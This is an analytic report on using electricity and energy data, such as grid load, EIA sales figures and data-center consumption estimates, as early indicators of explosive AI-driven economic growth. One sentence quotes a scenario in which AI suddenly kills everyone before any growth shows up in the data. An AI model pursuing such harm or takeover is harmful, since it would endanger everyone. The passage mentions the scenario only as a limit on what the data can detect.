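# Electricity and energy statistics as early signs of explosive AI-driven growth

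## What an electricity signal of explosive growth would have to show

Explosive growth means economic output growing many times faster than it does today. Some economists and forecasters think advanced AI could cause it. Official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, would confirm such growth only after it had begun. Electricity data might show it sooner, because AI models run on specialized chips that draw power, and grid operators measure demand for power hour by hour. An economy adding machines of every kind at many times the present rate would need power for those as well.

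Another reason for outsiders to look at electricity is that AI companies keep much of the direct evidence to themselves. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share their data on how fast their models improve in training. Even when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had privileged access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A large data center, however, needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and outsiders can find either.

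### How fast is explosive

Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as a 30% yearly rise in gross world product (world GDP), ten times the average of about 3% since 1900. Doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate, so output doubles in about 23 years at 3% and in 2.6 years at 30%. After ten years, output is about 1.3 times its starting level at 3% growth and almost 14 times at 30%.

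*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. An economy that lost a third of its output in a disaster and recovered it all the next year would grow by 50% that year but would not meet this definition.

The 30% threshold is a convention. Davidson notes that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% for "transformative AI", and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models one scenario in which growth climbs to 18% a year by 2045 and another in which it reaches 30% in 2028. Current growth is far below all of these rates. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

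### Faster AI, a building boom and a takeoff

People often confuse faster AI progress, a boom in building data centers, and an economy-wide takeoff, meaning the transition from ordinary to explosive growth. These events affect electricity use differently, and one can happen without the next.

There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The cause is disputed. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of ordinary research produced results all at once, just as OpenAI began using computing power it had previously failed to use. If so, part of the acceleration came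 from larger training runs, which draw more electricity.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a company's AI progress could speed up, at least modestly, while its power use stays on its old trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) did not explain the change. Their estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

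The building boom is much easier to observe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in late 2025, comparable to the peak power use of New York State. A boom also adds directly to GDP, because buildings and equipment count as investment. The IMF credits AI spending with offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas in 2026, a year of otherwise sluggish growth.

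A takeoff requires more than better AI and more data centers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and found that automating production would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, because machines could then build more machines without waiting for workers. Automating research alone might not. One of their models includes a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and gives a simple rule for steady growth:

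growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Suppose technology improves by 1.5% a year. With capital earning 33% of income, output grows 2.2% a year. If automation raises that share to 95%, with the remaining 5% going to land, output grows 30% a year. This growth comes from adding machines, so it should show in energy data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of twelve indicators, includes energy because its researchers expect such growth to need a lot of it even if AI systems become much more efficient. They see no decisive evidence of takeoff so far.

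AI could also transform the world without a takeoff in growth first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Economic and electricity statistics would give no warning of that scenario.

### Power and energy, capacity and consumption

Power is the rate at which a customer uses energy, measured in watts or, for large sites, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. Energy is power added up over time, measured in kilowatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh). Capacity is the most power a site can draw or a plant can supply. Consumption is the energy a site uses over a period. News reports on data centers usually give capacity, while national statistics usually give consumption.

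The load factor, average power divided by capacity, relates a data center's capacity to its energy use. A 1 GW data center with a load factor of 0.8 uses about 7 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8).

Annual consumption can also be converted back into average power. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, puts the consumption of all US data centers in 2023 at 176 TWh, an average of around 20 GW. If planned sites with 20 GW of capacity all opened and filled up, they would add an average of 16 GW at a load factor of 0.8, so they would not double consumption.

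Some capacity figures cover the whole site, including cooling, while others cover only IT power, the part that reaches the computing equipment. EPRI estimates that cooling and other building loads add 10–30% to IT power at large AI data centers, so two accurate figures for the same site can differ by that much.

### The chain from a plan to output

A data center affects the economy at the end of a long chain, and a different statistic covers each link.

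| Link | Statistic that covers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Interconnection queues, the lists of projects that have asked to join a grid | Many requests never become buildings |
| Power contract | Power purchase agreements, utility filings, equipment orders | Terms are often private, and contracts can lapse |
| Construction | Satellite images, building and air permits | A finished shell may hold few chips |
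| Metered load | Grid operators' hourly load, utility sales | Totals mix data centers with all other customers |
| Compute | Chip sales, company disclosures | Location and use are uncertain |
| AI capability | Benchmarks, pretraining loss | Laboratories hold the best data |
| Economic output | GDP and productivity figures | They arrive late, and agencies revise them |

The gap between the top and the middle of the table can be very large. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program, was on course to exceed 9 GW of capacity by 2029. At the time of the report, 0.3 GW was operating, about 3% of the planned total.

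Utility sales figures do not count behind-the-meter generation, such as power from a customer's own turbines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

The later links have problems of their own. A meter reading does not show whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or running experiments that came to nothing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's own tests, that capability is becoming harder to track as models improve. A capable model raises output only when businesses use it productively, which electricity data do not cover.

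### Two identities

Two equations help to keep these links apart. The first applies to a whole economy:

energy = output × energy intensity

Energy use equals output times energy intensity, by definition, because intensity is the energy used per unit of output. The equation becomes useful when applied to growth rates. If output grew 30% in a year and intensity fell 2%, energy use would rise about 27%. For energy use to rise only 3%, intensity would have to fall by about 21%. Whether a fall of that size is plausible depends on how intensity has changed in the past and on what the new output consists of. The equation also does not show what caused a change in energy use. Energy use can rise because output grew, or because a country built many data centers that have yet to produce much.

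The second equation applies to AI:

effective compute = power × utilization × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum calculating speed that goes into useful work, which EPRI puts at 30–40% in typical training runs. Hardware efficiency is the number of calculations per unit of energy. Multiplying power by utilization and hardware efficiency gives the rate of useful calculation. Algorithmic efficiency is the AI performance that developers get from a given amount of calculation. Performance rises with the product of all four factors, but not in proportion to it.

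Electricity data cover only the first term. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1,500 watts of capacity, including its share of server and cooling power, so a 1 GW site could hold about 670,000 of them. By EPRI's figures, Nvidia's next chip, the B200, does about 62% more computation per watt. If the owner replaced every H100 with B200s and kept the site at the same power, compute would rise by about 62% with no change in electricity use.

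The power needed for a single training run also depends on its length, since a longer run can do the same work with fewer chips. In EPRI's example, training compute grows fourfold a year, runs lengthen by 26% and hardware efficiency improves by 40%. Power then grows each year by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or 2.27. EPRI warns that these terms are not independent, since a more efficient chip may lead a company to do more calculation instead of drawing less power.

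### Four tests for a signal

Any electricity statistic can be judged by how early it arrives, how hard it is to fake, how often it gives a false alarm, and how often it misses a real takeoff.

How early a statistic arrives depends on its place in the chain and on how long it takes to publish. A connection request may come years before a site draws power. Grid operators publish load within hours or days, but load comes only from sites that are already running. Delay would matter more in a takeoff because the economy would change so quickly. If it grew 30% a year, a figure published two years late would describe an economy that had since grown by 69%.

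The cost of faking a signal matters because companies gain from looking large. An announcement can attract investors and suppliers whether or not the company expects to build, so observers cannot use it to tell confident companies from doubtful ones. A connection request costs more than a press release but far less than a data center, and a developer can file for several locations while planning to use one. Chips cost far more. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for xAI's cluster in Memphis, and few companies would spend that much without expecting to use the machines, since they could not otherwise recover the money. Metered load is also expensive to fake. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the 7 TWh in the earlier example would cost $350 million a year. A company can hide load for less by using on-site turbines, which keep it out of the utility's sales figures.

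A company's spending shows only that it expects future demand, and it may be wrong. Even if it is right and AI becomes a profitable market, the world economy could keep growing at 3% a year.

A signal must therefore also be tested for false alarms, and Bayes' rule shows how much they matter. As an invented example, suppose an observer gives a takeoff a 10% chance, and a certain signal appears in 90% of takeoffs. If it also appears in 60% of ordinary booms, seeing it raises the probability of a takeoff only to 14%. If it appears in 10% of ordinary booms, the probability rises to 50%. Some false alarms depend on where analysts set the threshold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts a series as mild evidence of takeoff once it reaches the 80th percentile of the values expected from its earlier history, and as strong evidence at the 95th. Even if nothing had changed, a series would pass the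 lower threshold about one time in five. US electricity generation currently rates as mild evidence, and output growth as neutral.

Electricity data could miss the start of explosive growth if AI progress speeds up through better software. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the key question about an "intelligence explosion" to be whether AI that improves itself can keep accelerating with compute held fixed. If it can, power data would show nothing unusual until the resulting systems began to change the wider economy. Global totals can also hide rapid growth in data centers' electricity use. Data centers of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, so doubling their consumption would have raised the world total by only 1.5%. Regional figures, or figures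 for data centers alone, would show such a change far more clearly.

A shortage of power could also hide the early stages of a takeoff. Erdil and Besiroglu list energy among the inputs that may be hard to expand fast enough for explosive growth. Where the grid has no spare capacity, metered load stays flat however much companies want to build. The unmet demand shows up instead in connection requests and prices, which are easier to inflate than metered load.

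## How energy use moves with economic output

Statisticians usually calculate energy intensity by dividing a country's total energy supply, including the fuel its power stations burn, by its GDP. The world used 3.76 megajoules, or about one kilowatt-hour, per dollar of output in 2023, according to Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, part of a yearly report on the United Nations' energy goals. Electricity intensity counts only electricity, not the gasoline burned in cars or the gas burned in boilers.

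An accounting rule affects energy intensity. Statisticians count all the heat in the coal a power plant burns, most of which never becomes electricity, but for a solar farm they count only the electricity. Replacing coal with solar therefore lowers energy intensity even if customers use as much power as before.

### The record to 2025

World energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, fell by 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2010 and by 1.8% a year from 2010 to 2023. In the later period, output rose 49% and energy supply 19%. In 2025 output grew 3.1% and energy use 1.3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Intensity therefore fell by nearly 2%, faster than its average of about 1.3% a year since 2019.

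China accounts for much of that change of pace. Its energy intensity fell by nearly 4% a year from 2010 to 2019, by only 0.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, and by more than 3% in 2025. The IEA thinks bad weather and a shift toward exports and heavy industry explain part of the slowdown, but considers the question open. Evidently, the annual decline in a large economy's energy intensity can change by three percentage points without any technological upheaval.

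Electricity use has tracked economic output more closely. It grew by about 3% worldwide in 2025, about as fast as output, so electricity intensity hardly changed. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026. If the world economy grows 3.1%, as the International Monetary Fund expects, electricity intensity will rise by about 0.5%.

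The American record is longer and has two clear breaks. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* covers 1950 through 2025 and includes the output of customers' own solar panels, which electricity sales leave out. Before 1973, energy use rose in step with GDP, and electricity use rose faster because the country was electrifying. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, energy use stayed roughly flat while the economy grew. Electricity use grew in step with GDP until the mid-1990s, then more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City dates the decline in electricity use per unit of GDP to the early 1990s.

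US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Because output grew 2% to 3% in each of those two years, electricity use per unit of output has roughly leveled off after three decades of decline. Koomey calls this "recoupling" but warns that a year or two of data is not enough to establish a trend. He finds no evidence of explosive growth at the national level.

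### Why electricity fell behind

*US electricity use no longer growing* (2016), from the American energy-efficiency group ACEEE, attributes the earlier stagnation partly to product efficiency standards, building codes and utilities' efficiency programs. Weather and the shift from heavy manufacturing to services probably contributed too.

Services weaken the link between electricity use and output because most of them use less electricity per dollar than factories do. Suppose manufacturing supplies 40% of a country's output and uses 0.5 kWh per dollar, while services supply the rest and use 0.1 kWh per dollar. If the economy grows 3% and all the growth comes from services, electricity use rises only 1.2%, so electricity intensity falls even though no machine has become more efficient.

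Electricity use and GDP often rise and fall together in the short term even when their long-term trends diverge, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing*. The mix of industries and the stock of machines barely change over a few weeks, so economists can use electricity data to measure sudden changes in output.

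### Electricity as a fast measure of output

*Electricity Use as an Indicator of U.S. Economic Activity* (Arora and Lieskovsky, 2016) found that the correlation between growth in US GDP and growth in electricity use over 40 years could be as high as 0.89. Squaring that figure implies that electricity growth could account for up to 79% of the variation in GDP growth. But correlation measures only whether the two growth rates rise and fall together. If electricity use grew exactly two percentage points more slowly than GDP every year, the correlation would be perfect even though electricity use fell further behind GDP each year.

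Cicala (2020), in *Early Economic Impacts of COVID-19 in Europe*, measured how far electricity load departed from its expected level during the lockdowns of spring 2020. To predict that level, he matched hourly load for European countries from 2016 onward with temperatures from weather stations. He then estimated how each country's load normally varies with the hour, the day of the week, the week of the year, holidays, and the need for heating and cooling. These factors typically explain more than 90% of the variation.

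In the week ending April 4, 2020, electricity load was about 10% below normal. It was down 23% in Italy and 15% in Spain, but slightly up in Norway and Sweden. Cicala's paper is dated April 8, only four days after that week ended. To estimate output from load, he used the US recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when GDP fell 4.3% from peak to trough and weather-adjusted electricity use fell about 5%. He expected this roughly one-to-one relation to weaken over longer periods, as prices and technology change how much electricity people use.

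Fezzi and Fanghella (2020), in *Tracking GDP in real-time using electricity market data*, went a step further and estimated GDP losses for 12 European countries. After adjusting load for weather, weekdays and holidays, they assumed that GDP changes in proportion to the electricity used outside the home:

change in GDP = change in load × 100 ÷ (100 − r)

Here r is the percentage of electricity that households use. If load falls 10% and households use 30% of the total, the estimated fall in GDP is 14%. For lockdown days, Fezzi and Fanghella replaced r with 1.4r because the IEA estimated that household use had risen 40%. This raises the estimated fall in GDP to 17%.

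Their results had a correlation of 0.98 with official GDP figures for the first half of 2020. But the lockdown formula is only a rule of thumb. If household use rose 40% while total load fell 10%, business use must have fallen 31%, much more than the 17% the formula gives. The close fit shows that the formula worked in those months but does not confirm the reasoning behind it.

Total demand can also mislead when some customers use more electricity and others use less. In a Federal Reserve study, *Electricity Demand as a High-Frequency Economic Indicator*, Blonz and Williams (2020) applied a similar method to Texas. Total demand fell by 4–8% early in the pandemic and had almost returned to normal by July and August. That suggested a recovery, but large businesses, which account for 39% of Texas demand, were still using about 10% less than normal. Households, which account for 35%, were using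 about 8% more. This breakdown was possible because Texas had smart meters almost everywhere, whereas the national figures for each US grid covered only total consumption.

Data on industrial customers alone measure industrial activity better. Lehmann, an economist at the ifo Institute in Germany, found that electricity consumption was the best available indicator of the current month's industrial production in Bavaria, and that one week of data was enough for a good prediction.

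Economists have also used electricity to check official GDP figures, reasoning that officials can overstate output more easily than power consumption. If a province reported 8% growth while its electricity use rose only 2%, for example, the gap would need an explanation. Cicala cites Lyu and colleagues (2018) on officials who adjust GDP to meet growth targets, and Chen and colleagues (2019) on China's national accounts.

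Such a gap does not prove false reporting, because a shift between heavy industry and services can change energy intensity by several percentage points, and so can the weather. Growth in China's electricity demand slowed from 7% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, largely because exceptional demand for cooling had pushed up the 2024 figure.

These methods are better at detecting the effects of a lockdown than explosive growth, because they measure departures from a recent normal. Fezzi and Fanghella, for example, set a separate baseline for each year from its first nine weeks to remove changes in technology and in the general level of activity, but this also removes growth from one year to the next. Growth of 30% a year would still be visible within a year, since output would rise by about a quarter between February and December. Whether electricity load rose too would depend on how much electricity was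 used per unit of output.

### What 30% growth would require

With output growing 30% a year and intensity falling 2%, as in the earlier example, energy use grows about 27% a year (1.30 × 0.98 = 1.274) and doubles in less than three years. If the world can expand its energy supply by only 5% a year, intensity must fall about 19% a year for output to grow 30% (1.05 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.81).

| Yearly fall in intensity | Comparison | Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years |
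|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | World, 1990–2010 | 28% | 12.2 times today's |
| 2% | World, 2025 (approximately) | 27% | 11.3 times |
| 4% | United Kingdom, 2010–23 | 25% | 9.2 times |
| 19% | Nearly five times the UK's rate | 5% | 1.6 times |
| 23% | Nearly six times the UK's rate | 0% | Unchanged |

The United Kingdom had the fastest fall in energy intensity from 2010 to 2023 among the 20 countries with the largest energy supply. India may have matched that pace in 2025, with a fall that the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates at over 4%. The United Nations set a global goal of 2.6% a year, but Tracking SDG7 reports that no major region averaged that much between 2010 and 2023. A 19% fall in one year would nearly equal the world's total fall over those thirteen years.

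Energy efficiency could improve faster in a rapidly growing economy than it has in the past. Old machines last for decades, so average efficiency usually improves slowly even when new models are much better. If the economy grew 30% a year, more than half of all equipment would be less than three years old, and average efficiency would quickly approach that of the newest models.

But this would be a one-time gain, limited by how much better the newest equipment is. According to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), new cars have become about 30% more efficient since 2005 and new air conditioners 45%. Even if all equipment improved by 45% at once, the gain would cover less than three years of the required falls. Progress has been much slower in industry, where energy intensity worldwide improved by only 0.2% a year from 2019 to 2023.

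For an economy to grow 30% a year while its energy use grows 5%, each added dollar of output would have to require only a sixth as much energy as the average dollar does today (5 ÷ 30). Between 2010 and 2023, world output grew 49% and energy use grew 19%, so each added dollar required about two-fifths as much energy as the 2010 average (19 ÷ 49).

### Factories or software

People who expect a takeoff to need a lot of energy usually picture an economy that grows by building physical things, such as robots, chips and the factories that make them. The chips need power, and the metal for robots and their motors takes energy to mine and smelt. Smelting a tonne of aluminum, for example, takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Mining also takes more energy as the best deposits run out, because a copper mine whose ore contains half as much metal must process twice as much rock for the same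 output.

Robots could use a lot of electricity. If each drew 1 kW around the clock, a billion of them would use 8,760 TWh a year, nearly a third of the electricity the world uses now.

The opposing view is that early growth could come from software and services, which AI might produce with little energy. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 12 kW and does the work of 130 office workers. It would use about 800 kWh a year for each worker it replaced. If each worker had produced $70,000 of services a year, the server would use about 0.01 kWh per dollar of output, compared with roughly 0.14 for the US economy as a whole. An economy could grow 30% in a year from work of this kind while its electricity use rose only 2–3%.

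The calculation depends heavily on how much computing a worker's job requires. The figure of 130 workers uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. His plausible range runs from a hundred times less to a hundred times more. At the top of that range, AI services would use more than 1 kWh per dollar, about eight times the US average, and even a takeoff in office work would stand out in electricity data.

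If a server can do a year of office work for a small fraction of a salary, competition will push down the price of that work, and the new services will add less to GDP than the old wages suggest. People would then spend more of their income on things AI had not made cheap, such as housing, food and manufactured goods, so sustained growth of 30% would eventually require physical production to grow quickly too. Growth in software could delay the signal in energy data by some years, but it is unlikely to remove the signal unless the new goods also need far less energy.

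### How fast machines could build machines

If robots and AI did all the work, the speed of physical growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. A simplified formula is:

growth = share of output reinvested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

As a round-number example, an economy might have a capital stock worth 1.5 years of output, with 7% of it wearing out each year. It would grow about 60% a year if it reinvested all its output and about 26% if it reinvested half.

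Fuller estimates use input-output tables, in which governments record how much each industry buys from the others, including goods such as steel, machinery and electricity. From these tables and data on each industry's equipment, economists can calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested all its output. The following results come from tables for 398 US industries, with robots and computing in place of workers.

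| How many hours factories run | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | All | 1.2 years | 80% |
| Every hour of the week | All | 9 months | 159% |
| As in a national emergency | Part, with the rest consumed | 2.2 years | 38% |
| Every hour of the week | Part, with the rest consumed | 1.2 years | 77% |

All four rates exceed the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but they depend on strong assumptions. Machines must do every job, including repairs and construction, and equipment must enter service in an average of one month and buildings in six. The calculations use a robot body cost of $30,000 and Carlsmith's central estimate of computing needs. Even if robot and computing costs were both ten times higher, the economy could still double in just over two years at today's factory hours, before allowing for construction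 delays.

The assumption of full automation matters much more. If some essential jobs still needed people, a shortage of workers would eventually limit everything that depended on those jobs. Chips may also be a bottleneck. They make up a small share of the capital a fully automated economy would need, but chip factories are complex and take years to build, and extra spending might not make them faster to build.

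The rates also apply to an economy that has already shifted toward machinery, metals and construction. The present US economy produces mostly services and consumer goods, and the shift would take several years. During that time energy use could grow faster than GDP, because the fastest-growing industries would be those that use the most energy per dollar of output. The calculation assumes no improvement in technology, so each industry's energy use rises in proportion to its output. Better technology would reduce the energy needed, but could also speed up growth.

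Most of the additional energy would probably have to be electricity. The remaining oil could support roughly one doubling of the world's capital stock, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would greatly damage the climate. Switching every US industry from fossil fuels to electricity would raise the country's electricity demand by about 42% before any growth. With present technology, nuclear power and solar power with batteries both need more capital than fossil-fuel plants, so an all-electric economy would grow more slowly.

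### Why rising electricity intensity is ambiguous

Electricity intensity would probably rise in an industrial takeoff, but it can also rise when people save energy by switching from fuel to electricity. A typical gasoline car driven 15,000 kilometers a year burns fuel containing about 9,500 kWh. An electric car covers the same distance on about 2,700 kWh of electricity, so switching raises electricity use but cuts the driver's energy use by more than two-thirds. Power plants worldwide turn an average of about 47% of their energy input into electricity, so the electric car needs about 5,700 kWh when their losses are included, which is still well below the gasoline car's use.

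A heat pump that replaces a gas boiler has a similar effect, because it draws most of its heat from the air or the ground. In both cases electricity intensity rises and energy intensity falls, while GDP may hardly change.

Electrification could speed up growth in electricity use for more than a decade without any acceleration in the economy. The Kansas City Fed cites a scenario in which widespread use of electric cars, heat pumps and similar equipment raises US electricity intensity by 23% by 2040, while the economy grows 2% a year. Electricity use would then grow by a little over 3% a year, faster than in 2024 or 2025.

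Data centers that do not yet earn much also raise electricity intensity. The IEA attributes about half of the 2025 growth in US electricity demand to data centers.

Fuel use helps distinguish between these explanations. If electric cars and heat pumps are driving electricity demand, gasoline and heating gas use should fall as electricity use rises. In an early industrial takeoff, fuel use would probably rise too, because mines, ships and steelworks still depend on fossil fuels. World demand for oil, gas and coal each grew by about 1% or less in 2025. Electric cars used 38% more electricity than in 2024 and data centers used 17% more, but most of the growth in world electricity demand came from industry, household appliances and other commercial buildings.

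## Metered electricity demand

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes most of the figures on American electricity use, and those it releases soonest are the least detailed.

| Series | Delay | Detail | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly grid demand | About an hour | Area of the grid | Grid operators can correct errors |
| Monthly sales | About two months | State and four groups of customers | EIA rescales them to match the annual survey |
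| Annual sales | Nine or ten months after the year ends | Individual utilities | EIA issues an early version in summer and a final one in the fall |

### From the meter to the published figure

The hourly figures come from balancing authorities, organizations that keep supply equal to demand in their part of the grid. EIA (2025) counts 63 of them in the contiguous United States. EIA's online monitor shows demand for the previous hour (EIA, *Product Highlight*, 2022).

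Balancing authorities do not add up customers' meters to get this figure. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the data, they measure what power plants in their area generate and subtract what flows out to neighboring areas:

demand = generation − net exports

If local plants generate 20,000 MW and another 2,000 MW flows in from outside, demand is 22,000 MW. This total covers every customer, so an increase from a new data center can be hard to distinguish from one caused by cold weather. Data centers are easier to detect when many of them change their power use at once. In July 2024, a cluster of them in Fairfax County, Virginia, went offline, removing about 1,500 MW of load within minutes, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*.

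Monthly sales figures come from customers' meters. Each utility reports its sales by the end of the following month, and EIA instructs it to divide them among residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers. Data centers and cryptocurrency miners belong in the commercial group, along with hotels, hospitals, schools, street lights and chargers for fleets of electric vehicles. Companies face penalties of up to $13,273 a day for failing to report and gain little by overstating sales, so these figures are hard to inflate.

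About 650 companies report to EIA each month. They generally account for at least 80% of sales in each category, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). EIA estimates the rest from how much the reporting companies' sales have changed since the last annual survey. If their sales are up 5%, EIA assumes roughly the same growth at the other companies. It aims for a standard error below 1% in each state and customer group.

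The formula could miss a data center in the territory of a small rural utility. A 100 MW site with a load factor of 0.8 uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. EIA classes a utility as small if it sells less than 200,000 MWh, so one such site would more than quadruple a small utility's sales. The increase would not appear until the annual survey unless EIA added that utility to the monthly sample.

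The annual survey covers all of the roughly 3,400 companies in the industry. Once it is final, EIA corrects the monthly figures, as EIA's *Technical notes* explain:

revised month = preliminary month × (annual survey total ÷ sum of the preliminary months)

If the preliminary monthly figures add up to 50 TWh and the survey finds 51 TWh, EIA raises every month's figure by 2%. EIA released its final figures for 2024 in October 2025, so the January 2024 figure took about 21 months to become final.

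Even final figures depend on how utilities classify their customers. EIA acknowledges that the line between commercial and industrial customers has always been vague, because power companies do not know everything about the businesses they serve. Some data centers may therefore be counted as industrial customers.

### The latest US readings

EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published on November 10, forecasts that the power sector will generate a record of almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, up 2.7% from 2025. It attributes the increase to commercial demand and a hot summer. For 2027 it projects growth of only 1.2%, partly because it assumes milder summer weather.

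Growth of 2.7% is faster than the roughly 2% annual growth in generation since 2021 reported in EIA's December *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025). That outlook forecast growth of 1.7% for 2026. EIA (2026) published its first forecast for 2027 in January, and Walton (2026) reported the September forecast in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*.

| Date of EIA forecast | What it measures | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
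|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Power-sector generation | 1.7% | No forecast |
| January 2026 | Electricity use | 1% | 3% |
| September 2026 | Electricity use | 2% | 2% |
| November 2026 | Power-sector generation | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Generation and use differ slightly, mainly because power lines lose some electricity, so each forecast is best compared with an earlier one of the same measure. Between December and November, EIA raised its forecast of 2026 generation growth by one percentage point, or about 43 TWh, which is as much as six 1 GW data centers use in a year.

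EIA's January forecast implied that electricity use would rise 4.0% over 2026 and 2027 together (1.01 × 1.03 = 1.040), and so did its September forecast (1.02 × 1.02 = 1.040). EIA moved growth from 2027 into 2026 but barely changed the level it expects at the end of that period.

Forecasts for single regions have moved much further. In November 2025, EIA expected demand on the main Texas grid to grow 6.0% in 2025 and 15.7% in 2026. A month later it expected 5.0% and 9.6%, lowering its forecast of 2026 demand by about 6%. The earlier forecast had relied too heavily on large customers' plans, and EIA corrected it after using metered load to check how much of their new demand had arrived.

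### Virginia and Oregon

The effect of data centers on electricity demand is much easier to see in the states where they cluster. Virginia's annual commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*, a reprint of an EIA article. That increase is equivalent to about 3.4 GW of continuous demand, and only Texas had a bigger one. EIA considers data centers the main cause but also names electric vehicles and the switch to electric heating and appliances.

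Peak loads in the area served by the utility Dominion, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, help separate data center growth from the effects of electric heating and weather. The summer peak rose 23% from 2019 to 2025, or by about 4.5 GW. The winter peak rose 45% over six years, or by about 7.9 GW. Data centers run all year and need, if anything, more cooling in summer, so they should have raised the summer peak at least as much as the winter one. Electric heating and differences in the weather probably explain most of the 3.4 GW gap between the two increases. An analyst who looked only at winter peaks could overestimate the growth of data centers by three-quarters.

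Data centers' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use to about* (2026). Even if the state's total use had stayed flat, data centers' consumption must have risen by about 23% a year. Oregon's economy grew far more slowly, which shows that one industry's electricity use can grow explosively in one place for ten years while the economy around it grows normally.

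### Estimating data centers' share

Because utilities report data centers together with other businesses, national figures for their consumption are estimates. Many start from the equipment. Researchers find out how many servers, chips and network devices companies have bought, estimate the average power each draws, and add cooling and other losses:

consumption = number of devices × average power per device × PUE × 8,760 hours

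Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Suppose a data center has a PUE of 1.2 and 100,000 AI servers that draw an average of 6 kW each. It uses 6.3 TWh a year. If the servers are busier than expected and average 7.2 kW, it uses 7.6 TWh with the same number of servers.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses this approach. It forecasts that US data centers will consume 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's previous report put the share at about 4.4% in 2023, up from just under 2% in 2018. Growth from 176 TWh in 2023 to the 2030 forecast would average about 20% a year.

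Smith and colleagues also tested how the result changes with their assumptions.

| Assumption | US data centers' consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 649 TWh |
| Companies install less equipment | 578 TWh |
| AI chips have shorter working lives | 590 TWh |
| Companies install more specialized graphics chips | 664 TWh |
| AI servers are busier and use more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| Lowest and highest combinations | 521 and 843 TWh |

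The estimates depend most on how heavily AI servers are used, which outsiders know little about. Chip sales are easier to trace. The estimates range from 17% to 25% growth a year. Even the highest implies fast but not explosive growth, with the industry using about 15% of US electricity in 2030.

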